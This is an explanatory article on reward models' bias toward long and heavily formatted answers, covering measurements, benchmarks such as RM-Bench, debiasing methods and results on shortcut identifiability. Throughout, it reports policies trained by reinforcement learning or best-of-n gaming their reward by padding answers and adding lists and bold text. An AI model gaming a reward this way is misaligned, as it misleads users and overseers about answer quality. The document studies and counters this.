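# Debiasing reward models against length and formatting shortcuts without labels for the shortcut

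## Why do reward models come to prefer long and heavily formatted answers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be high when people would judge the answer to be good. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a pretrained language model, then training the model on records of which answers people preferred. They use it in place of human judgement where asking a person every time would be too slow or expensive.

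Many reward models score longer answers, and answers with bullet points and bold type, higher than their content deserves. Length and formatting are shortcuts, meaning surface features that predict the preferred answer in the training data but that the reward is not meant to measure. Debiasing a reward model means making it rely less on these features while keeping what it has learned about quality. Researchers who can name the feature in advance can measure it and correct for it. This is harder when nobody has labelled which training examples contain the shortcut or which answer it favours.

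This fault matters because reinforcement learning from human feedback and best-of-n selection both search for answers with high rewards, and adding a bulleted list is much easier than getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second language model, the policy, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. Best-of-n selection involves no training. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward.

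### From a preference to a loss

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks may come from paid annotators, chatbot users, website upvotes or another language model.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 3.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The margin, which is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, is 2.0. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns a margin into a probability:

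$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected answer and r is the reward. A margin m of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the chosen answer is preferred. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(m), which is 0.13 for this pair. If the two scores are swapped, the margin is −2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

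The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward of 3.0 has no meaning on its own. The loss concentrates learning on the pairs that the model gets wrong. Its slope with respect to the margin m has size 1 − σ(m), which is 0.88 at m = −2 and 0.12 at m = +2. Once any feature, deep or shallow, has pushed a pair's margin well above zero, the model learns little more from that pair.

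A preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry objective must therefore infer what mattered from patterns across the whole dataset, and that some patterns are much easier to find than others. Checking a mathematical answer takes something like symbolic verification, so a reward model trained on mathematics pairs tends to rely on a proxy such as how detailed the solution looks.

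### A mild tilt in the data, a strong one in the reward

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues made the classic measurements by training reward models on three open datasets, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one; the experiments used 100,000 pairs. RLCD contains 40,000 synthetic dialogue pairs, in which a language model wrote the two answers under different instructions, for example with a request to be unhelpful added for the worse one.

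A rule that always picks the longer answer would be right on 56 to 63% of these pairs, but the preference for longer answers varies by dataset. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that the chosen answer was longer in 31.5%, 59.8% and 67.8% of pairs in three image-and-text preference datasets, so in the first of these the shortcut favors shorter answers.

An imbalance of this size justifies only a very small bonus for length. On Stack, the longer answer wins 59.6% of the time. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would minimize its Bradley-Terry loss on this data by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.596/0.404), or about 0.39. This bonus would lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.675. A reward model that also detected quality well could include a bonus that small without much harm.

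The trained reward models depended on length far more than that suggests. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and reward within each group of eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. The table shows these averages alongside the length bias in the data and the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly.

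| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Length–reward correlation, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Length–reward correlation, length-balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, length-balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

A correlation of 0.72 means that little besides length affects the score, even if the bonus per word is small. This fits WebGPT, where the correlation is highest and the reward model had learned little besides length, since its accuracy is only about six points better than that of the length rule alone.

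Training records give similar evidence. Singhal and colleagues logged the margin of every training pair over several epochs and averaged them, leaving out the first epoch as too noisy. Most pairs stayed near zero, which means the model had hardly learned to separate their two answers. When the team sorted the pairs by average margin, the share in which the longer answer was the chosen one rose steadily with the margin. The longer answer was the chosen one in most pairs that the model ranked correctly and with confidence, while the shorter answer was the chosen one in the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes. A fairly small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is usually chosen, may therefore account for much of what the model learns.

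Why should the weak rule get learned ahead of the real one? A small theoretical model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) treats it as a race. One part of a network can pick up the real feature, with strength βᶜ, and another part the spurious feature, with strength βˢ, which agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. At the start of training the spurious part grows faster exactly when

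$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

and in that case the loss on the examples where the shortcut misleads goes up from the first step. With α at 59.6%, the factor 2α − 1 is 0.19, so length comes out ahead if its signal is a little over five times as strong as that of the real feature. This would be a high bar for two features of similar difficulty. Length, though, is about the simplest thing a network can read off a text, while a wrong step in a derivation is among the hardest. The derivation assumes an idealised network and equal feature strength in every example, so the factor of five is an illustration and no estimate for any actual reward model.

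### Why balancing the lengths was not a cure

If the data favour long answers, the obvious fix is to balance them. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in steps of ten tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They then discarded pairs until, for each size of difference, the longer answer was chosen as often as the shorter one. The lower half of the table shows that the results varied by dataset. On WebGPT, the correlation vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, accuracy held up better, but the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the data no longer favoured long answers.

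A plausible explanation for the RLCD result is that length correlates with other features, such as detail or a willing tone, that still predict the label after balancing. A reward model that favors those features will still score long answers higher. Training only on the low-confidence pairs, on the theory that the easy pairs caused the problem, did not help much either. The correlation on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to 0.67, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets.

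Stack was the exception. A policy trained against the balanced Stack reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 at the start, and a panel of simulated judges preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. One other change lowered the correlation on every dataset (to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43) without reducing accuracy. It added artificial pairs in which the rejected answer to a prompt beats a chosen answer taken from a different prompt. These pairs are built without regard to length, and they train the reward model to rank an impressive-looking answer lower when it answers the wrong question.

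In the same experiments, reinforcement learning with such a reward lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. They then trained a policy with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred this policy's answers to the starting policy's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

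Those judges were language models and may also favor long answers, as the paper acknowledges, but length alone did not determine their choices. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy gave longer WebGPT answers than the length-only reward did, and those longer answers won only 48% of comparisons. These older experiments used small models and early datasets, but the same pattern, in which a tendency is weak in the data but strong in the reward, has since appeared with formatting.

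### Lists, bold text and emojis

Preferred answers also tend to be more heavily formatted. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from rival chatbots. They found lists in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. In AlpacaEval benchmark data, where GPT-4 was the judge, the gap for bold text was much wider, at 42.8% against 16.8%. GPT-4 also favoured emojis, but the human users showed hardly any preference for them.

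Researchers tested reward models by taking answers that contained a given formatting pattern and removing only that pattern. A model with no formatting bias should prefer the formatted version about half the time. One widely used Bradley-Terry reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, preferred the version with bold text in 95.5% of cases and the version with a list in 68.5%. Yet in its training data, bold text appears in just 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones. Emojis are slightly rarer in that dataset's preferred answers than in its rejected ones, and the model preferred the emoji version only 15% of the time.

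A reward model can learn these preferences from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing the patterns from a preference dataset and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. It chose the list version in 51.0% of test pairs and the bold version in 57.5%. With 200 test pairs per pattern, chance moves these figures by three or four points, so 57.5% is at most weak evidence of a preference for bold text. They then added a few doctored pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. When doctored pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it rose to 77.5%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the preference to 88%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer.

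These pairs are unusual in that only the formatting can explain the label. A reward model would learn the bias less efficiently from ordinary pairs in which the formatted answer also happens to be better. The experiment therefore shows how easily a format bias can arise, but it is weaker evidence of how one usually does.

Filtering out the biased data was a poor remedy. In a second experiment, an unfiltered reward model chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Removing all pairs with either pattern brought both figures close to 50%, but it discarded 57% of the dataset and lowered accuracy in all four categories of RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Accuracy on the harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Filtering also did not keep these formats from becoming more common in the policy's selected outputs. With the baseline reward model, whose training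 data contained no lists or bold text, best-of-n selection still returned more of both as n grew from 1 to 256.

The drift was larger with a doctored reward model. Best-of-n selection raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, raising the share of the policy's answers with bold text from 0.4% to 22.7% and the share with lists from 27% to 46.9%.

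Correcting a reward model's known biases does not fix the others. OffsetBias-RM is FsfairX trained further on data designed to counter several other biases. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its preference for bold text was lower than FsfairX's, at 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined how preferences in training data carry over to reward models, using the Skywork preference collection, on which many open reward models train. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers had list-style structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. The team then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared reward models' choices with people's. Averaged over length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlation between the exaggerated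 feature and the choices was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, a difference the average hides. This matters for debiasing because part of the models' preference for lists reflects people's own preference, and for some prompts the user wants a list or a long answer.

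### How RM-Bench measures the problem

Ordinary test pairs cannot separate style from substance, because the better answer is often also the longer one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that varies style and substance independently. It has 1,327 test items covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer for most items, so a reward model cannot tell them apart by the author's general style. Unit tests and known solutions determined correctness in code and mathematics, and human annotators checked the chat answers.

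In one example, a reward model gives a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer false but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raises the score to 4.66.

Each answer comes in three styles. The originals are detailed and use Markdown, the simple markup behind headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o stripped the Markdown to make a detailed plain version and then summarised that into a concise one. Three styles of the correct answer against three styles of the incorrect one make nine pairings, which fall into three splits:

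| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one on the Easy split, matches it in style on the Normal split, and is shorter or less heavily formatted on the Hard split. Each split's score is the average accuracy over its three cells, and the overall score is the average of the splits, so a reward model can have a good overall score even if it is much less accurate on Hard than on Easy.

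The margin can be treated as the sum of two parts, c for the content differences the model detects and s for a bonus that goes to the more elaborate answer. On Normal pairs, where the styles match, the bonus cancels and the margin is c. On Easy pairs the margin is c + s, and on Hard pairs it is c − s, so the model gets a Hard pair wrong whenever s is larger than c. A reward model that detected neither content nor style would score about 50% on all three types, while one that judged only style would score 100% on Easy and zero on Hard. A low Hard score with a high Easy score is therefore evidence of reliance on style rather than general weakness, particularly if the model often picks the correct answer on Normal pairs.

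The table below gives results for six models. The first and last rows come from Liu and colleagues. The second is an ordinary baseline from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), trained from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork collection. The other three come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
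|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B baseline | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score among the models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, but it did worse than guessing on the Hard split. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, where errors are hardest to spot and even a small bonus for style can decide which answer scores higher. The 2026 baseline shows the same pattern, so ordinary training on open data still produces the fault. A 70-billion-parameter model does somewhat better. Very large-scale curation helps more, but how much depends heavily on the underlying language model. After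 training on the same 26 million pairs, one 8-billion-parameter model scores 70.1 on Hard and another scores 86.5.

The Hard score alone can be misleading, as the SOLAR row shows. SOLAR does better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests that it gives plain answers a bonus. Shrinking s raises Hard accuracy and lowers Easy accuracy even if the model learns nothing new about content, so we should expect successful debiasing to reduce Easy accuracy somewhat. But pushing s below zero raises Hard accuracy further only by introducing the opposite bias.

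*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words and a padded correct answer of about 480. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but picked it much more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models did worse with the padded version and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Three of the four newer models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which still does better on Easy than on Normal in RM-Bench, so a reward model can apparently reward formatted detail and penalize padding at the same time.

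## What does it mean to have no labels for the shortcut, and what must be assumed instead?

A shortcut label marks whether the shortcut is present in a training pair and which answer it favours. For length and formatting, a few lines of code can produce these labels by counting words, bullet points and bold phrases, so a method can use them throughout without an annotator. Code can't do this for features that nobody has thought to count. Fein and colleagues, for instance, found that strong reward models are also biased by the order of answers and towards the styles of particular language models, neither of which a word count would reveal.

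Debiasing methods therefore differ in how much information about the shortcut they require. At one extreme, every training pair has a shortcut label. Developers can then separate the pairs where the shortcut favors the chosen answer from those where it favors the rejected one, and train until the model does well on both groups. Older methods for correcting shortcuts in classifiers work this way, but such labels are often hard to get for preference data, as Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) point out in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*.

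Instead of labeling every pair, one can name a feature, such as length or flattery, and have a program or a language model measure it, which takes less work. Measuring length gives the same information as labeling every pair, but a measurement of flattery is only as accurate as the detector.

A developer who cannot measure the feature may still know a family of edits that should leave the reward unchanged, such as stripping out Markdown. Or the developer may have only a small test set in which style conflicts with correctness, like the Hard split of RM-Bench. Such a test can reveal the failure but not which training pairs caused it. In the most limited case, the developer has only the preference pairs and an assumption about how shortcuts behave, such as that networks learn them early. "Without labels" properly describes these three situations, where nobody marks the training pairs and no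 program counts a chosen feature in them.

### Methods that start from a named feature

Much of the work on length bias assumes that the shortcut is already known. The simplest such method, length balancing, lowered accuracy on all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used. They also subtracted a length penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. On two of the datasets, the policy then failed to improve its reward, and on the third, simulated judges preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's only 44% of the time.

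*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) moves the correction into the training of the reward model. The model gets two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. One produces a quality reward, r^Q, and the other a length reward, r^L. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, so together they must still predict which answer people chose. A second loss pushes length into its own head:

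$$\left|\rho(r^{Q}, L)\right| - \rho(r^{L}, L)$$

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the linear correlation over a training batch. The loss is lowest when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output does not correlate with it at all. A third loss keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal, which discourages them from using the same information. After training, developers discard the length head and use only r^Q.

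In a test on the OpenAssistant preference data, this reduced a rank correlation between length and reward from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But on counterexample pairs, the 34% of test pairs where the shorter answer was chosen, the quality head was right only 45.4% of the time. This is better than the 39.3% from ordinary training but worse than chance. One likely reason is that the loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, so the longer of two answers to the same prompt can still tend to get the higher reward. The counterexample pairs may also be harder.

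Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object to the assumption of a linear relationship between length and reward. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, allowing it to become biased. A small network that receives only the length of each answer then learns to predict the reward. Whatever it can predict must come from length or something correlated with length. In the last stage, training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time. The small network is refitted to the rewards, and the reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for any correlation with the small network's predictions.

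In the fitted curve, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct short answers too little or long answers too much. The table gives accuracy on all test pairs and on the two kinds separately. The first two rows use OpenAssistant data, and the rest use Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the chosen answer is longer in 58% of pairs.

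| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Vicuna 7B, ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
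| Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM comes close to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair, and its overall accuracy hardly changes. When the Qwen reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers, FiMi-RM's picks had a length-adjusted win rate of 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for ODIN's and 68.3% for the ordinary model's. Zhao and colleagues concede that the target is questionable, because people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, so the right correlation with length may not be zero.

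Both of these methods need a new training run. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model instead. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on a measurable feature c of the answer:

$$r(x, y) = r^{*}(x, y) + b(c(x, y))$$

To estimate the bonus at a given length, the method fits a line through the scores of answers of about that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then subtracts the fitted value. Suppose that answers of around 2,000 characters score 1.5 on average and those of around 500 characters score 0.9. If a long answer scores 0.4 higher than a short one, the method subtracts the 0.6 difference that length alone would predict, and the short answer now scores 0.2 higher.

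Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The paper's main reported gain, 3.11 points on RewardBench, comes from a version that subtracts a fixed length penalty before applying the fitted correction. Counting headers, lists and bold phrases instead of characters also gave an average gain of 1.86 points.

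Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that there are enough answers of every length and that the bonus changes smoothly with length. Both conditions are mild. Their argument depends most on a third assumption, that the difference in true quality between any two lengths averages out to zero. If longer answers are better on average, the fitted curve includes real quality, and the method subtracts it along with the bias.

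DIR, from Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, is the most general of the named-feature methods. It penalises mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, whether or not their relation is linear. Each training pair has a label b, such as 1 if the chosen answer is longer and 0 otherwise. A small classifier predicts b from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that is larger when the classifier predicts b well, so it learns representations that reveal less about b.

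The effect on length bias was modest. After training on the Skywork data, the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for ordinary training. The ordinary reward model scored long answers higher even though the chosen answers in its training data were shorter on average, at 623 tokens against 707 for the rejected ones, including the prompt. A developer who looked only at average lengths would have seen no reason to correct for a bias toward long answers.

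DIR did better on formatting. When Li and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with doctored pairs, DIR cut the preference for bold text and for lists from around 90% to about 52% or less. Accuracy on RewardBench's easier chat questions fell from 98.3% to 93.0%, but rose from 71.4% to 80.1% on the harder ones. The figures for ordinary training exactly match those in the original formatting study, so Li and colleagues may have reused the published results instead of running that training again. Some of the gain could therefore come from a different starting model.

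### A shortcut that nobody named

Each of these methods corrects only for the feature it names. Length balancing equalises word counts but leaves lists and bold text unchanged. In ODIN, the length head can absorb length, but a bonus for emojis can only end up in the quality head, which developers keep. Post-hoc calibration subtracts only a function of the named feature, c. FiMi-RM's small network receives a single number per answer, and DIR's classifier learns from a label that someone had to define.

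Developers can name more features. Li and colleagues altered a dataset so that 40% of it contained a flattering opening phrase, usually in the chosen answer. A DIR model that corrected only for length raised accuracy on the Hard split from 39.9% to 44.3%. Adding a penalty for flattery raised it to 46.9%, so correcting for length alone had left some bias. But when 80% of the data was altered, the second penalty added only 0.4 points. Ye and colleagues included several shortcuts in one training objective, with detectors ranging from a word count to a language model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) resets the neurons that respond most to five named features, without training, but leaves the use of lists for future work.

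A list of named shortcuts has no natural end, and correcting the ones on it can make others worse, as happened with list formatting in OffsetBias-RM. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single feature tends to redirect optimisation towards the rest.

Software might be able to draw up the list. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for surface features that predict the label, and applies it to the preference benchmark RewardBench 2 without telling it what to look for. In one of the six subsets, nine of the ten strongest features did not involve particular words, and length and formatting dominated. In the subset that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate features passed. That subset may have no surface pattern, or it may have one that the program's vocabulary of features cannot express.

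Even a complete list of the features that predict the label would mix shortcuts with legitimate features such as correctness and completeness. Someone or something still has to decide which of them the reward should depend on.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose one answer in each of 100 preference pairs is longer because it contains extra material, and the annotator chose the longer answer in 80 of them.

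In the first world, the people asking wanted the extra material. Annotators read both answers and preferred the more complete one, and their 20 choices of the shorter answer were mistakes made through inattention. In the second world, the short answer already contained everything the person needed. Annotators skimmed and chose the longer answer because they took its length as a sign of effort, except in the 20 cases where they read closely.

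The prompts, answers and marks are identical in both worlds, so training can extract only the same information from them. A reward model that adds a bonus b to the longer answer minimises its Bradley-Terry loss at b = log(80/20), or about 1.39, which lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. This bonus is roughly right in the first world, because it stands in for something people valued, but the right bonus in the second world is zero.

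Now suppose that a debiasing method multiplies the loss on the 20 counterexample pairs by a sample weight w. The best bonus becomes

$$b = \log\frac{80}{20w} = \log\frac{4}{w}$$

With w = 4 the bonus vanishes. This repairs the reward model in the second world but damages it in the first, where it quadruples the influence of the annotators' mistakes. The 100 pairs give no reason to prefer w = 4 to w = 1, and a million more pairs from the same annotators would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

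Anyone could read the answers and judge whether the extra material was padding. Real reward models have a chance of doing the same because they start from language models that have already learned a good deal about what people find useful. But this judgement comes from outside the preference labels, so it is one of the assumptions, and we can't use the labels to check it.

In real datasets, length surely reflects content that the user wanted in some pairs but not in others. Balancing length across the whole dataset makes the reward model worse on prompts that call for long answers.

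### The general result

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this difficulty extends beyond length. They study data pooled from several environments, which are subsets that arose under different conditions, such as different groups of annotators. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label varies. They aim to learn a model that uses only invariant features, without knowing which environment each example came from.

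The example has two features, each of which either matches the label or does not, and two environments of equal size. In one version, the first feature is invariant and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other version, the second feature is invariant and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the first matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

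Pool the environments and both versions give the same data:

| Feature that matches the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only the first | 11.25% |
| Only the second | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

The steady feature is easy to pick out when the environments are marked, but no algorithm can identify it without the marks, however much data it has. The theorem extends this to any pooled dataset that contains spurious features. Another account of how the data arose always fits equally well, and under that account some of the spurious features count as invariant.

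Lin and colleagues then built the two versions with images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In CMNIST, the digit's shape is invariant and colour is the shortcut, while in MCOLOR the roles are reversed. At test time the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it scores far below 50%.

| Method | Knows the environments? | CMNIST (shape is right) | MCOLOR (colour is right) |
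|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the invariant feature only | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy on the training data in both cases, so its collapse on CMNIST could not be predicted from training accuracy. IRM, which is given the environments, did well on both datasets. EIIL infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model, assuming that this model relies on the shortcut. That assumption holds on CMNIST, where EIIL matches IRM. On MCOLOR the ordinary model had relied on the right feature, and EIIL removed that reliance. LfF, which concentrates on the examples that a simple network gets wrong, failed on CMNIST but did well on MCOLOR.

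Debiasing without labels can still work on real data where the method's assumption holds. The theorem rules out only a method that works whatever process produced the data. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove a positive result for reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, but they assume a specific process that generates the data. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. They also note that some methods described as label-free still rely on a small labelled validation set to tune their settings.

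Their remedy is to divide the data into environments using extra information recorded with each example, such as its date or location. The method searches for the division under which the model's errors look most inconsistent, then penalises the model for relying on features whose relationship to the label changes between environments. Preference datasets often include similar information, such as the source of each pair or the annotator's identity, but this helps only if the shortcut's influence differs between sources or annotators.

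And it may not differ. Lin and colleagues define invariant features as the direct causes of the label. In the second of the two worlds above, length *is* a direct cause of the label, because annotators were swayed by it. If every group of annotators is swayed to the same degree, length passes the test of invariance. It is still a shortcut because the developers don't intend the reward to measure it, and no division of the data can reveal that intention.

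The same point holds for inferring what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They show that any reward function fits any behaviour with a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

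Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior would not find the right one, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the exact opposite and chooses the actions that serve those wants worst. Their argument holds even with complete knowledge of how the person behaves in every situation, which is much more than a preference dataset provides. They conclude that observation must be combined with normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake.

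### What each family of methods assumes

Methods without shortcut labels get around these results by assuming something about shortcuts that is often true. Training on ties, pairs whose two answers count as equally good, also requires a way to find or make such pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) goes further by picking the ties that most affect reliance on the shortcut. Wang and colleagues' reweighting method also needs a measurement of the behaviour they want to change. The last column of the table gives a case for each assumption where it would mislead.

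| Family | What it assumes about the shortcut | What it needs besides preference pairs | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample weights from a shortcut-reliant model | Networks learn it earlier or more easily than quality | Nothing, or a small set for tuning | Quality is the easier thing to learn, as colour was in MCOLOR |
| Scoring answers without their questions | It does not depend on the prompt | Nothing | Real quality, such as clear writing, also shows without the prompt |
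| Counterfactual edits | It changes under surface edits while the content stays the same | A family of edits | The edit removes something the user needed |
| Ties | It is among the things that differ between equally good answers | Pairs of equal quality | One answer is in fact better |
| Benchmark-guided reweighting | It shows up as errors on a benchmark | A small test set that sets style against correctness | The benchmark does not test for it |
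| Changes inside the network | The network represents it separately from quality | Varies, from nothing to examples of the feature | The same internal features carry both |

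## How can a model that relies on the shortcut supply the training weights?

An auxiliary model that used only the shortcut to guess which answer people chose would be right on pairs where the shortcut favours the chosen answer and wrong on the counterexample pairs. A developer could use its predictions in place of the missing shortcut labels and give the pairs it got wrong more weight when training the real reward model. Several methods do roughly this, but they differ in how they stop the auxiliary model from learning anything better than the shortcut and in how they turn its predictions into weights.

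### The ideal weights

Take again the 100 pairs in which annotators chose the longer answer 80 times. Show the two answers in random order, let s record which of them is longer, and let y record which of them the annotator chose. A perfect shortcut-reliant model knows the exact probability of y given s, which is 0.8 if the longer answer won and 0.2 if it lost. Now weight each pair by one over that probability:

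$$w = \frac{1}{p(y \mid s)}, \qquad w\,p(s,y) = \frac{p(s)\,p(y \mid s)}{p(y \mid s)} = p(s)$$

Here p(s, y) is the share of pairs with a given combination of length and label. The 80 pairs get a weight of 1.25 and the 20 get a weight of 5, so each group's weights total 100. After weighting, the share no longer depends on y, so length doesn't predict the label and a reward model can no longer lower its loss with a length bonus.

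The formula needs only a probability, so nobody has to name the shortcut. It also works when the shortcut varies in strength. If the longer answer wins 55% of the time when the lengths are close, the pairs it wins get a weight of 1.8 and the pairs it loses get 2.2. If it wins 90% of the time when one answer is far longer, the weights are 1.1 and 10. Because the auxiliary model's loss on a pair is −log p, the ideal weight is the exponential of that loss.

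Large weights make the result noisier because it then depends heavily on a few pairs. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 64 for these 100 pairs. It would be 19 if the longer answer had won 95 times.

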